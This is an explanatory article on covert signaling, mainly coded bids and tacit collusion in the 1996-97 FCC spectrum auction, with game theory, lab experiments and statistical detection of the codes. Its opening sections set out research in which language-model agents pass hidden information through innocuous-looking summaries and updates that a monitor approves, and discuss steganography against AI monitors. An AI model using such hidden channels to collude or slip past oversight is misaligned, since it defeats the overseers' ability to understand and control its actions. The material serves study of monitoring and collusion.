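# Covert signaling through observable actions: coded bids in spectrum auctions and hidden messages between language models

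## What does it mean to signal covertly through a visible action?

A covert signal is information that an action or message conveys while also serving an ordinary purpose. A well-documented example is the telephone company USWest's bid of $313,378 for a radio license in Waterloo, Iowa, in an auction that the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ran from August 1996 to January 1997. The bid beat the previous high bid, held by McLeod, a company that was also competing with USWest in Rochester, Minnesota. The last three digits, 378, were the FCC's number for Rochester, so McLeod could tell why USWest had outbid it in Waterloo and that USWest wanted it to stop bidding in Rochester.

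In *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, Cramton and Schwartz (1999) call this a code bid, meaning a bid whose last three digits, in whole dollars, identify a market. The digits cost USWest only $378, about 0.1 percent of the price. The two economists, who had advised the US Department of Justice on the auctions, caution that their evidence is circumstantial and that the apparent signaling may be coincidental.

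More recently, researchers have asked whether language-model agents can do something similar. These agents are language models that act over several steps by sending messages or using tools. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the term "AI agent" more broadly, for any AI system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them somewhat independently, using tools where the goal calls for them. Companies and researchers who run language-model agents often use a monitor, a person or program that inspects the agents' actions for forbidden conduct. They may also keep an action log, a stored record of what the agents did and said.

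An agent's status report to another agent is ordinary work, as a bid is in an auction, but its wording can also carry other information. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simple game. One model, the sender, saw one of four possible secret values and then chose one of four summaries of the same public report. All four summaries were accurate, and none mentioned the secret. A second model, the receiver, saw the chosen summary and guessed the value. Both models then learned only whether the guess was right.

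### Codebooks and bits

For a signal to work, sender and receiver need to share a codebook, a mapping from signals to meanings. USWest and McLeod already had most of one, because the FCC had divided the country into local markets numbered 1 to 493, and every bidder knew the numbers. But a number only identified a place. McLeod had to infer from the license USWest had just bid on, and from where the two companies were already competing, that USWest wanted it to leave Rochester alone.

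The models in Dineen and colleagues' game had no such list. Four summaries can be paired one to one with four secret values in 24 ways, and any of these would have worked perfectly if both models had used the same one. Whether two agents can use a codebook is therefore a separate question from whether they can settle on one that nobody gave them.

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of four equally likely options takes two such questions, one to narrow the four to two and another to choose between those two. A free choice among four summaries can therefore carry 2 bits. In general, a choice among *N* equally likely options carries log₂ *N* bits, the number of times one must double 1 to reach *N*. Naming one of 493 markets takes about 8.9 bits. Three trailing digits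 allow a thousand endings, or just under 10 bits, which is enough to encode a market number.

These figures are upper limits. A sender who nearly always picks the same summary conveys much less than 2 bits per message, because the receiver could have predicted most of the choices. A receiver without the codebook will guess the secret value correctly one time in four, as it would with no message.

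Even two bits can be worth protecting. In a second experiment by the same researchers, the sender had instructions to keep secret which of four network connections was malicious. A receiver that learned those two bits knew which connection to block.

### Three degrees of concealment

How well a covert signal is hidden determines what a monitor can do about it. We can distinguish open codes, private codes and statistically undetectable signals.

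An open code is one that anyone who notices it can read. The auction codes were open codes. After each round of bidding, the FCC published every bidder's name and the amount and time of every bid, and the market numbers were also public. Government lawyers could evidently read the codes too. In the complaint that opened one of the U.S. Department of Justice's lawsuits over them, *United States of America v. Mercury PCS II, L.L.C* (1998), they alleged that the bidder Mercury knew its rivals could see the codes, and that one rival, High Plains, saw them and understood the offer.

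The senders had deniability because an observer who sees a bid usually cannot tell why the bidder made it. In *United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998), the U.S. Department of Justice listed several ordinary reasons for a company to bid on a license it had so far ignored. The company might have wanted the license all along and held back, changed its plans, spotted a bargain, or needed to stay active to keep its right to bid later. It might also have wanted to raise a rival's costs or send a message.

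Odd trailing digits had innocent explanations too. Cramton and Schwartz note that the bidder NorthCoast ended many of its bids with 011 as a kind of signature. Since 11 is also a market number, someone looking only at the digits could easily have mistaken the signature for a coded message.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Omnipoint added market numbers to its bids because a bid alone could leave a rival unsure of its purpose, and the numbers reduced that doubt. They also made the purpose clearer to investigators. A bidder could avoid that exposure by leaving the numbers out and relying on the punishment alone, which Cramton and Schwartz call a retaliating bid, but then the rival had more to work out.

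Only a partner with the right key or interaction history can read a private code. A key is secret information that the two sides share in advance. An interaction history is the set of earlier exchanges that an agent remembers and uses to interpret new messages. In the network-security experiment of Dineen and colleagues, the sender wrote its own updates, and a monitor checked each one against the public report before delivery. After 60 rounds, in the strongest pairing of models, the receiver identified the malicious connection 98.8 percent of the time. Given the same updates without its memory of earlier rounds, it was right 26.2 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. The monitor, which had the text but not the history needed to interpret it, had approved all of those final updates.

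*The Evolution of Covert Signaling* (Smaldino, Flamson and McElreath, 2018) defines covert signaling among people as sending information that the intended audience receives accurately but that is obscure to everyone else. One example is the political "dog whistle," a statement with one meaning for the general public and a more specialized one for a particular group. This definition is close to the one at the head of this section, but narrower, because it requires that outsiders miss the meaning. A code bid would fail that requirement whenever an outsider looked up the market number, though it would still carry information under cover of an ordinary purpose.

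A statistically undetectable signal goes further, because an outsider cannot tell that there is anything to decode, even with plenty of data on how the sender normally behaves. Suppose a commuter has always chosen between two equally good routes by tossing a coin. For one month, the commuter instead follows a prearranged message, scrambled so that it looks like a run of coin tosses. Someone who counts the trips will find the same frequencies and the same absence of pattern as before, but a partner who knows how to unscramble the sequence can read it. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives the classical standard for a hidden message as being statistically indistinguishable from samples of harmless behavior. This standard assumes that someone knows what harmless behavior looks like, which is plausible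 for coin tosses but much less so for text written by language models.

Hiding messages in this way is called steganography, which the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines as communicating "in a way that hides the existence of the communication." Encryption hides a message's content but not the fact that someone sent it. An undetectable signal is steganography in the full sense, and a private code is steganography in practice as long as the monitor takes the messages for ordinary ones. The auction codes barely qualify, because an observer could miss them only through inattention or a willingness to believe in coincidence.

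How well a signal is hidden also depends on who is looking. A monitor that obtained the receiver's full history and learned from it as the receiver did might be able to read a private code. Strangeness is not a reliable sign of a hidden message. Anwar and colleagues point out that text containing one can look entirely normal, and that odd text from a language model may be a harmless by-product of its training.

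### Collusion with and without an agreement

Covert signals attract attention mostly because they can support collusion, which is coordination against the interest of a third party. In a market, competitors collude to raise their profits. In the spectrum auctions, the third party was the US Treasury, which received the proceeds. The OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Algorithms and Collusion* (2018) distinguishes explicit collusion, which competitors maintain through an explicit agreement, from tacit collusion, in which they coordinate without communicating. Tacit collusion is possible because each competitor recognizes that its best move depends on what the others do.

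Code bids are hard to classify as either tacit collusion or explicit agreement, because the bidders did communicate, but through their bids, without needing to meet or sign anything. Cramton and Schwartz treat the result as tacit collusion and note that their working definition differs from the legal ones. The U.S. Department of Justice instead sued three bidders, Omnipoint, Mercury and 21st Century, in November 1998, alleging that they had used the codes to reach actual agreements in violation of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. It filed proposed settlements the same day. Omnipoint consented to its settlement without a trial and without admitting anything, so the case produced no ruling on how to classify coded bidding.

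The classification matters in practice because, as the OECD notes, antitrust rules generally do not cover pure tacit collusion. A prosecutor who cannot show an agreement may have no case, however well coordinated the conduct. For most purposes, though, collusion is tacit if the parties reach it through their conduct, without an explicit agreement. This definition also works for AI agents, because it does not require deciding what would count as a contract between two programs.

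Collusion and covert signaling can also occur separately. Firms that watch each other's posted prices may settle on high ones without sending any hidden message. The covert signals that Smaldino and colleagues study mostly help people cooperate, by letting them find others who share their views without antagonizing those who do not.

### What "transparent" can mean

An observer might call the FCC's auction completely transparent and wonder how bidders could collude in it. This is puzzling partly because "transparent" can mean that bids are recorded, that bidders can see each other's bids, or that observers understand what the bids mean.

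Recording means that the overseer keeps a complete account of what happened. For AI agents, this account is the action log. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) advise developers to make agents auditable by logging each agent's inputs, tool uses, outputs and their outcomes, along with the model's written reasoning. Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime.

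Mutual visibility means that the agents or bidders can see one another's actions. This can help them collude for two reasons. First, a signal sent through an action has to reach its audience. USWest's digits could reach McLeod only because the FCC showed every bid to every bidder. A companion paper, Cramton and Schwartz's *Collusive Bidding* (2000), links the bidders' ability to send messages to the full revelation of bidding information. Second, colluders need to check that their partners are keeping to the arrangement and punish those who are not. The OECD raises this concern about online markets, where pricing software lets firms detect a rival's price cut and retaliate very fast. It adds that if regulators forced companies to publish their pricing algorithms, collusion could become easier.

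A record that only the overseer can read gives colluders neither of these advantages. It still gives investigators the sequence of moves, which the U.S. Department of Justice used to set out, round by round, how Omnipoint and a rival had stopped competing for a license in Toledo, Ohio. In the FCC's auction, the published bids were both the investigators' evidence and the bidders' channel. An auctioneer can separate the two by storing every bid and showing bidders less, but bidders then learn less about what others would pay. In the FCC's auction, that information helped companies refine their own estimates of what the licenses were worth, which were uncertain because the wireless technology was new.

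Understanding an action means being able to tell what it was for. Casper and colleagues call this legibility and list it as a separate principle from auditability. An agent can satisfy one without the other. The monitor in the network-security experiment had every message but failed to detect what the messages conveyed. Anwar and colleagues give the simpler example of a French text, which may be full of information but useless to a reader who knows only English. They call what a particular reader can extract "usable information," and the amount in the same complete log can vary greatly with the reader's keys, prior knowledge and computing power.

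## How did bidders put messages into their bids, and why did rivals comply?

USWest bid on Waterloo in an auction whose rules let companies see and respond to one another's bids for months. Bidding ran from August 26, 1996, to January 14, 1997, according to the FCC's *Applications of Mercury PCS II, LLC* (1997), an order about one bidder's licenses. Economists call it the DEF auction, after the three frequency blocks for sale. The FCC offered one D, one E and one F license for mobile-phone service in each of 493 numbered markets, 1,479 licenses in all, and reserved the F licenses for smaller companies. In total, 153 bidders registered.

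### The auction format

The FCC used a simultaneous ascending auction, with bidding in rounds and every license open until a round passed with no new bid on any of them. In each round, a company could bid on any license it was eligible to win. The highest bid so far on a license was its standing high bid, and beating it usually took a raise of 5, 10 or 15 percent (always 10 percent after round 126). Bidding stopped after 276 rounds, and the standing high bidders won and paid what they had bid.

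Every license stayed open to bids until the last round so that a company that lost one city could move its money to another, or drop a license that was useful only together with the one it had lost. This also let a company bid against a rival at any point on any license the rival held.

Companies typed their bids in whole dollars. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) notes that most bids were in exact thousands, so an ending like 378 stood out. After the FCC published a round's bids, bidders could briefly withdraw standing high bids, subject to a penalty, and the FCC published the withdrawals too.

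### USWest and "378"

USWest and McLeod were competing for the D license in Rochester and had traded bids there in rounds 52, 55, 58 and 59. In round 59 USWest also bid $313,378 on the E license in Waterloo, where McLeod's bid of $287,000 had stood since round 24. USWest had shown no earlier interest in Waterloo.

McLeod took Waterloo back in the next round for $345,000, $58,000 more than its previous bid there. It bid on Rochester again in round 62. In round 64 USWest outbid McLeod in Rochester and used the same technique in a second Iowa market, Marshalltown, with a bid of $62,378. McLeod retook Marshalltown but never bid on Rochester again. Cramton and Schwartz, who reconstructed the sequence, add that USWest was punishing McLeod in several other markets at the same time.

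Klemperer points out that the two punishing bids cost USWest nothing, because McLeod outbid both of them. But if McLeod had not rebid on Waterloo, USWest could have ended up paying $313,378 for a license it had not seemed to want. Punishing a rival this way is safest when the rival almost certainly wants the license back and the bid is well below what the rival would pay.

The code also took time to work. Between the first code bid and USWest's winning bid, the price of Rochester rose by another 21 percent, from $875,000 to $1,059,000. USWest won the license but paid more than it would have if McLeod had backed down immediately.

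### Omnipoint and "444"

A later sequence involved three F licenses: Toledo, Ohio (market 444), Salisbury, Maryland (398), and Lancaster, Pennsylvania (240). The U.S. Department of Justice described the bids below, and its interpretation of them remained an allegation because Omnipoint settled.

| Round | Lancaster (240) | Salisbury (398) | Toledo (444) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 166 | NextWave is high bidder (since round 47) | Omnipoint is high bidder (since round 11) | NextWave is high bidder (since round 146) |
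| 167 | | $51,000 (NextWave) | |
| 168 | | | $1,251,015 (Omnipoint) |
| 169 | | | $1,377,001 (NextWave) |
| 170 | $513,444 (Omnipoint, then withdrawn) | $67,444 (Omnipoint, then withdrawn) | $1,515,002 (Omnipoint) |
| 171 | $514,000 (NextWave); $512,444 (Omnipoint) | $68,000 (NextWave); $66,444 (Omnipoint) | |
| 172 on | No further bids | No further bids | No further bids |

NextWave moved first, taking Salisbury from Omnipoint in round 167. Omnipoint responded by taking Toledo from NextWave, which then took it back. In round 170 Omnipoint bid on all three licenses. Before the round ended, it withdrew every bid except the one on Toledo. The final digits of both withdrawn bids were Toledo's number.

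Rivals could still read the message in a withdrawn bid, because the FCC had already published the amounts. Cramton and Schwartz describe bidding and then withdrawing as a variation on ordinary code bidding. After the withdrawal, the rival can regain its license by repeating its old bid, so the maneuver gets the rival's attention without necessarily raising the price it pays.

In round 171 Omnipoint bid on Salisbury and Lancaster again, with the same three digits and exactly $1,000 less on each. It could bid less because it had withdrawn its earlier bids. The lower amounts probably let Omnipoint repeat the message with less risk of winning, since NextWave could beat the new bids in the same round by bidding slightly more than the withdrawn amounts, and it did.

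Neither company bid on any of the three licenses again. Omnipoint had Toledo, and NextWave had two smaller licenses that complemented those it was holding around Philadelphia and Washington. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that NextWave had been willing to pay more for Toledo than Omnipoint's final bid, and that it stopped bidding only because of the exchange.

### Mercury's two-way code

Mercury put codes in its bids for both the license it wanted and the license it was using to threaten a rival. It wanted the F license in Lubbock, Texas (market 264). Its rival High Plains was also bidding there, and had been the high bidder for the F license in neighboring Amarillo (market 013) since round 68.

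A third company was also competing for Lubbock at first, and Mercury sent its first code only after that company had stayed out for three rounds. In round 117 Mercury bid $1,375,013 on Lubbock. The last three digits, 013, were the number for Amarillo, the market Mercury would attack if High Plains kept bidding on Lubbock. High Plains did so, and in round 121 Mercury bid $1,615,264 on Amarillo, ending with 264, the number for Lubbock, which it wanted for itself. Cramton and Schwartz call this pairing reflexive code bidding.

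High Plains retook Amarillo and returned to Lubbock, so Mercury repeated the cycle. After Mercury bid $2,326,013 on Lubbock in round 127, High Plains stopped bidding on that license, and Mercury did not bid on Amarillo again. Lubbock's price had risen 69 percent since the first coded bid.

High Plains gave in to Mercury's threat but objected to it. On November 26, while the auction was still running, it asked the FCC to disqualify Mercury from further bidding in Lubbock and Amarillo. According to the FCC, Mercury did not dispute that it had used trailing numbers, but called them a common practice and denied breaking any rule. High Plains still ended up with a reasonable outcome, winning the F license in Amarillo and entering Lubbock with a different license, the D.

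### Messages without a code

NorthCoast signaled to NextWave without using market numbers. In rounds 158 to 160, the two were trading bids for the F license in Canton, Ohio. After NextWave took the lead, NorthCoast bid $1,339,011 on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. NextWave's bid of $1,217,000 there had gone unchallenged for more than a hundred rounds. The ending 011 was only NorthCoast's usual signature. NextWave retook Harrisburg for $1,473,000, $256,000 more than its earlier bid. NorthCoast then bid $947,011 on Canton, and NextWave did not respond.

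The bid's timing and target indicated which license it was about, as the number 378 had in USWest's bids. NextWave had just outbid NorthCoast on one license, and in the next round NorthCoast outbid NextWave on another that nobody had bid on since round 56. This works only if the two companies are competing for one license, or at most a few. When they are competing for many, an uncoded bid could refer to any of them.

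A bidder can sometimes make a rival an offer through price alone. Klemperer describes a 1999 German auction of ten blocks of spectrum, in which each new bid had to beat the last by at least 10 percent. The phone company Mannesmann opened with 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1 to 5 and 20 million on blocks 6 to 10. Adding 10 percent to 18.18 gives almost exactly 20. T-Mobil, Mannesmann's only serious rival, inferred that it could have the first five blocks for 20 million per megahertz if it left the other five alone. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the spectrum at the same price. A T-Mobil manager denied there was any agreement, but said the company had interpreted Mannesmann's first bid "as an offer."

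Mannesmann and T-Mobil could signal a split without a list of numbered markets because the rule on minimum raises was public, the blocks divided neatly in two, and there were only two serious bidders. The 493 markets of the DEF auction had no such obvious division, which helps explain why some bidders there spelled out what they wanted.

### Why backing down could pay

Suppose two bidders compete for two licenses, each worth 10 to either bidder, and the lowest allowed bid is 1. If each bids 1 on a different license and then stops, each wins a license for 1 and earns 9.

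If one bidder tried to take both licenses and the other did nothing, the first would earn about 18, ignoring the small raise needed to win the second license. But the other bidder will see the new bid at the end of the round, while both licenses are still open, and can respond by competing for both. Prices then rise to 10, and neither bidder earns anything. Given this threat, each bidder does better to leave the rival's license alone and earn 9.

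The economist Paul Milgrom used an example of this kind, with licenses worth 1 instead of 10. As Albano, Germano and Lovo (2006) explain in *Ascending auctions for multiple objects*, each bidder bids the minimum on its own license as long as the rival has never bid on it, and otherwise competes for both licenses up to their full value. If one bidder follows this rule, the other cannot do better than to follow it too, which makes the pair of strategies an equilibrium.

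The threat to compete for both licenses is credible because once one bidder is bidding up to full value on both, the other cannot gain by holding back. Competing for both is therefore also an equilibrium, and bidders can fall back on it if cooperation breaks down.

Low prices survive in the example because both licenses stay open until bidding stops on both, so each bidder can still retaliate against the other. If each license instead closed as soon as a round passed without a new bid on it, a bidder whose own license had closed could bid on the other without fear of retaliation. Albano and colleagues cite Milgrom's result that, under separate closing, each price ends up no more than one minimum bid below full value.

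The example is harsher than what happened in the DEF auction. McLeod faced a higher price on particular licenses, and the prospect of more increases if it kept bidding in Rochester, but not the loss of all its profit on everything it held. For a company with many licenses at stake, the threat of higher prices could be reason enough to give up one contested market.

### One long auction and many repeated ones

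The folk theorem, a group of results in game theory, is the standard explanation of how rivals cooperate without a contract. It shows that players who meet repeatedly, with no known final meeting, can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future. A discount factor δ between 0 and 1 measures their patience. It is the value today of one unit of profit at the next meeting, and it can also include the chance that the next meeting happens.

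Let *c* be what a bidder earns in each auction by cooperating, *d* what it earns in the one auction where it cheats, and *p* what it earns in every later auction as punishment. Cooperating forever is worth *c*/(1 − δ). Cheating now is worth *d* + δ*p*/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

δ ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *p*).

With the numbers above, *c* is 9, *d* is 18 and *p* is 0, so the threshold is 9/18, or 0.5. A bidder who values the next auction's profit at least half as much as this one's has no reason to cheat. If five bidders had to share the same two licenses over time, each would earn 3.6 per auction on average. The threshold would then be at least 0.8, so bidders in larger groups need to be more patient.

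This calculation fits a series of separate auctions in which a cheater can gain the 18 before anyone reacts, for instance because bids are sealed. In a single auction with many rounds, however, companies profit only from the final allocation. A rival can therefore respond to an attempt to take both licenses before it earns anything, so patience hardly matters.

The two cases also differ in how they end. If everyone knows which of a series of auctions will be the last, no one can be punished for cheating in it. Bidders who expect cheating in the last auction then have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and cooperation can break down in every auction back to the first. In a simultaneous ascending auction, any new bid keeps the auction open, so a bidder who bids on a rival's license gives the rival another round in which to retaliate.

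Both kinds of reasoning may have mattered to the companies in the DEF auction, since the FCC sold spectrum in a series of auctions and some companies took part in more than one. But the bid sequences above do not depend on companies taking part in more than one auction, because in each sequence the punishment came within a few rounds.

### Low prices when bidders have secrets

In the simple example, each bidder knows what the licenses are worth to the other. Real companies do not, so they need a way to find out who wants what. *Collusion via Signalling in Simultaneous Ascending Bid Auctions with Heterogeneous Objects* (Brusco and Lopomo, 2002) shows that low-price equilibria exist even when bidders' values are private. Each bidder opens with a minimal bid on the object it wants most. If the two bidders choose different objects, they stop there. If they choose the same one, they raise its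 price until one of them prefers to settle for the other object. If either bidder departs from this pattern, both start bidding competitively.

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk give a numerical example in *Collusion and equilibrium selection in auctions*. The first bidder values object A at 96 and object B at 72, while the second values them at 6 and 54. If the two compete as usual, the first bidder wins both objects, at prices of 6 and 54. With signaling, the first bids 1 on A, the second bids 1 on B, and the auction ends. The seller receives 2 instead of 60, and B goes to the bidder who values it less.

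The first bidder does worse by accepting the split in this case, earning 95 instead of the 108 it would have earned by competing. It accepts because it knows from the opening bids only that the second bidder prefers B, and doesn't know how little the second bidder values A. If the second bidder's values were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, competing would earn the first bidder about 75 on average, which is less than it earns from the split.

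In the second example, both bidders prefer the same object. The first bidder values A at 38 and B at 8, while the second values A at 36 and B at 29. Both start by bidding on A. When its price reaches 8, the second bidder can bid 9 and earn at most 27, or take B for 1 and earn 28. It switches to B, so the seller gets 9 in total instead of the 44 that competition would have brought.

This kind of signaling is less useful with more bidders. With three or more, the strategy is to compete normally until only two are left, when prices may already be high. Having objects that are worth more together hinders collusion less than having more bidders does. In an earlier summary, *Complementarities and Collusion in Auctions with Multiple Objects*, Brusco and Lopomo report that bidders can still collude when owning both objects brings a large bonus, even though nobody gets the bonus if they split the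 objects.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn (2005) also showed, in *Low-Revenue Equilibria in Simultaneous Ascending-Bid Auctions*, that bidders can keep prices below the competitive level under mild conditions. They thought these conditions were likely to hold in many places where sellers had recently adopted such auctions. As in Milgrom's example, the threat of punishment keeps each bidder to its share.

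Prices can also stay low without threats. Cramton and Schwartz discuss a simpler auction in which two bidders compete for two identical items. The price rises steadily, and each bidder can reduce the number of items it asks for but never increase it. Each bidder values the two items equally, at some amount between 0 and 100 that the other does not know. Suppose a bidder's value is 60 per item. If both bidders ask for only one item at the start, the auction ends at a price of zero and this bidder earns 60. If it holds out for two items while its rival asks for one, it wins both only if the rival's value is below 60, and its expected profit is 36. Each bidder is better off asking for less right away, so a low price alone is weak evidence of signaling.

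These models show that low-price outcomes can be stable, but explain less about how real companies would find one. Cramton and Schwartz doubt that bidders in the DEF auction could have relied on a simple shared strategy, because the licenses and the companies' budgets and existing holdings varied so much. They think bidders used signals to work out who would get which licenses. On this view, a code bid mainly helps bidders choose among many possible divisions of the licenses, and the threat behind it would have existed without the code.

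### When did people collude without talking?

Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested whether people could find such outcomes in practice. They ran 40 laboratory sessions with 120 groups, mostly of undergraduates at five universities. Each group had two or five members and took part in a series of up to 25 auctions of two fictitious objects. Before every auction, the computer drew each person's value for each object at random, from 1 to 100. Participants could communicate only by bidding and did not know which auction would be the last.

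The auctions stayed open as long as anyone kept bidding on either object. In an earlier version of the study, *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001) report that auctions with groups of two typically closed after 40 seconds without a bid, and those with groups of five after 30 seconds. In some sessions, a participant who won both objects received a bonus of 50 or 101. Some participants had taken part in a previous session.

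The researchers classified a group as collusive if its average price was less than half of what ordinary competition would have produced, ignoring any bonus.

| Group size | Bonus for winning both | Previous experience | Collusive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | None | 3 of 30 |
| Two | None | In groups of various sizes | 3 of 6 |
| Two | None | In groups of two | 7 of 12 |
| Two | 50 | None | 5 of 16 |
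| Two | 101 | None | 0 of 16 |
| Two | 101 | In groups of two | 2 of 11 |
| Five | None, 50 or 101 | With or without | None |

Pairs could therefore collude without talking, but only about a fifth of them did. Without a bonus, one new pair in ten colluded, compared with more than half of the experienced pairs. These rates depend partly on how collusion is defined. In the 2001 version, which also counted groups with moderately low prices, 9 of the same 30 new pairs failed to compete fully.

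Bidders in the collusive pairs behaved much as Brusco and Lopomo's theory predicts. When there was no bonus, 20 of the 26 people in these pairs used their opening bid to indicate their preferred object at least three-quarters of the time, compared with 14 of the 70 people in the competitive pairs. The collusive pairs also split the two objects in more than 80 percent of their auctions.

When there was a bonus for winning both objects, splitting them would have wasted it. In more than 70 percent of these auctions, the collusive pairs had one person win both, and they often took turns at low prices. Taking turns depends on repetition, because the person who steps aside today must trust the other to do so later. Even the pairs that split the objects knew they would probably meet again, so the experiment only partly tests collusion within a single auction.

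The data also contain signs of punishment, though these are harder to interpret. Across the experiment, 79 people bid more than the objects were worth to them in at least two auctions, and only one of them was in a collusive group. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk suggest that many of these bids were retaliation, since they usually came after a rival had bid more than 5 on both objects. But nearly everyone bids that high on both objects in a competitive auction, so some of the overbidding may have been error or irritation.

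None of the groups of five colluded. Without a bonus, their prices averaged 1.6 percent above the competitive prediction. Signaling within one auction would rarely have helped them, because with five bidders the theory predicts prices below the competitive level for only about 5 percent of possible sets of values. They could still have taken turns winning at minimal prices over the series, which would have been far more profitable.

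Signaling depended on how many companies still wanted a particular license, and that number was often small even though the DEF auction had 153 bidders. Cramton and Schwartz count an average of 0.7 serious bidders per F license in the first five rounds, and 2.4 for each market's D and E licenses combined. Many contests had come down to two companies by the time the codes appeared, and Mercury sent its first code only after the third bidder for Lubbock had stopped bidding.

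## How were the coded bids found, and what did they cost the seller?

The sequences described above are among the clearest in the DEF auction, but they do not show how common signaling was. To find out, Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids. A bid can end in a market number by accident, so they could not identify signals by that alone.

### Why matching digits were weak evidence

Of the 1,000 possible endings, 493 were market numbers. If bidders had chosen their endings at random, about 49 percent of the bids, or some 11,400, would have ended in a market number. Any particular number, such as Rochester's 378, would have appeared about 23 times.

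Many real bids were in exact thousands, which made accidental matches rarer overall, but a few numbers still came up far more often than they would in random endings. Cramton and Schwartz found 1,551 bids ending in 1, the number for Aberdeen, South Dakota. They ignored all of these because the bidders were more likely trying to beat a rival's bid in the same round by a dollar. Like NorthCoast, the phone company GTE had a signature. In earlier auctions, it had ended its bids with the digits that spell its name on a telephone keypad.

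A bid that ends in a market's number is stronger evidence of signaling when it fits the bidder's recent actions. A random three-digit ending matches a given market's number only once in a thousand bids. If a company loses the lead in Rochester, market 378, and then places a bid elsewhere ending in 378, coincidence is unlikely unless the company ends most of its bids that way. The search for coded bids therefore had to establish which companies were competing with each other, and in which markets.

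### From 23,157 bids to 37 bouts

Cramton and Schwartz wrote a program that took each bid in turn, assumed it was a retaliating bid, and checked whether the recent bidding supported that assumption. A bid remained a candidate only if it met three conditions:

- The bidder had not bid on any license in that market in the previous ten rounds. If it had, it might simply have wanted the license.
- The company it outbid had itself outbid the bidder on some license in the previous two rounds, which supplied a motive.
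- The bidder had also bid in the contested market within two rounds of the suspected retaliation. Otherwise it was unclear what the retaliation was for.

USWest's first coded bid, on Waterloo, met all three.

The program returned 1,397 candidates from rounds 10 to 40. Cramton and Schwartz set these aside, reasoning that few seriously contested markets were settled that early. They examined the 559 candidates from later rounds by hand. Bids ending in market numbers were easier to find, so they looked for those in every round.

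The manual review was partly subjective. Cramton and Schwartz generally rejected a candidate if the bidder had punished its rival once, failed, and not tried again. They also rejected an uncoded bid that worked immediately if the bidder had shown earlier interest in the license, because the rival's retreat could have been a coincidence. An uncoded bid was too ambiguous to count if the two companies were competing in several markets at once. A bid on a license that a third company had recently tried to win was also too ambiguous, because the supposed victim did not hold the license securely. Cramton and Schwartz say it is probably impossible to list every factor they considered, so another researcher applying the same rules might not identify exactly the same cases.

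The final count was 37 bouts, 23 with code bids and 14 without. A bout could be a single bid or a long campaign. In one, USWest pursued the E license in Salem, Oregon, from round 57 to round 79 and punished a rival in 14 other markets. The bouts included punishing bids on 75 licenses and more than 90 bids ending in relevant market numbers. Those 90 or so bids were about 0.4 percent of all bids, whereas if endings had been random, 49 percent of all bids would have matched some market's number.

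The coded cases are hard to attribute to chance. If each of the 559 candidates had a random ending and only one market it could refer to, fewer than one ending, on average, would match that market. There were 23 coded bouts, 19 of which began after round 40. The comparison is rough because endings were not random and some bidders were competing in several markets, but accidental matches would have to be far more common than this estimate to explain so many cases.

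The uncoded cases are less certain because they depend only on timing and who outbid whom. A similar search of two later FCC auctions, reported in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008), gives some idea of how often such patterns arise by accident. In the 2006 auction, the search found 317 apparent bouts with the loosest criteria and 38 with the strictest. In the 2008 auction, bidders could not see who held which license, so they could not easily have punished a particular rival, but the search still found 275 bouts with the loosest criteria and 17 with the strictest. Some of those bidders may have guessed whom they were bidding against, but many of the matches were probably coincidences.

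The number of cases also varies between studies. The advocacy group Public Knowledge described a study in which Gregory Rose applied Cramton and Schwartz's method to the 2006 auction and found 31 cases, slightly fewer than Bajari and Yeo's strictest count. Bajari and Yeo stress that such statistics do not prove tacit or explicit collusion.

Cramton and Schwartz are similarly careful about their own cases: "We make no claims concerning the actual intent of the bidders."

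### Did the codes make retaliation work better?

Cramton and Schwartz counted a bout as successful if the signaling bidder placed the winning bid on the license it wanted within five rounds of retaliating. By this measure, 12 of the 23 coded bouts (52 percent) and 7 of the 14 uncoded ones (50 percent) succeeded.

There were too few bouts to show whether the codes helped. If each bout is treated as an independent trial, the data are compatible with a success rate for coded retaliation anywhere from about 30 percentage points lower to 35 points higher than for uncoded retaliation. The range should be even wider, because the bouts were not independent. Mercury and Omnipoint together started 14 of the 23 coded bouts, while NorthCoast started 5 of the 14 uncoded ones and won 4 of those. Differences between the companies could easily hide an effect of the codes or be mistaken for one.

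The manual review also skewed these rates. Leaving out single failed attempts made retaliation look more successful than it was, and leaving out uncoded bids that worked immediately made it look less successful. Cramton and Schwartz thought the second omission might be more serious.

At least one company, AT&T, seems to have managed without codes for most of the auction. It used them in round 20, in a contest for Birmingham, Alabama, and then relied on uncoded retaliation. Cramton and Schwartz suggest it stopped using codes because it had much to lose from attracting the FCC's attention.

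### The direct loss

The seller's loss on the licenses that companies won by signaling depends on what those licenses would have sold for otherwise, which nobody observed. Cramton and Schwartz estimated those prices from the 473 markets where no company had won a license this way. They related the price per resident to the prices of similar licenses in earlier auctions, the number of serious bidders in the first five rounds, and each market's population, growth, density and income. They also included the number of existing microwave links, which a winner might have to pay to relocate. They then predicted a price for each license won by signaling and subtracted the actual price.

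They made this forecast first with ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting such a relationship, and then with two-stage least squares, which took into account that prices on the F licenses and on the D and E licenses affected each other. The estimated losses, in millions of dollars, were as follows.

| Licenses won through | Ordinary least squares | Two-stage least squares |
|---|---|---|
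| Code bids, D and E | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Uncoded retaliation, D and E | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| Code bids, F | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Uncoded retaliation, F | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| Total | 17.5 | 12.3 |

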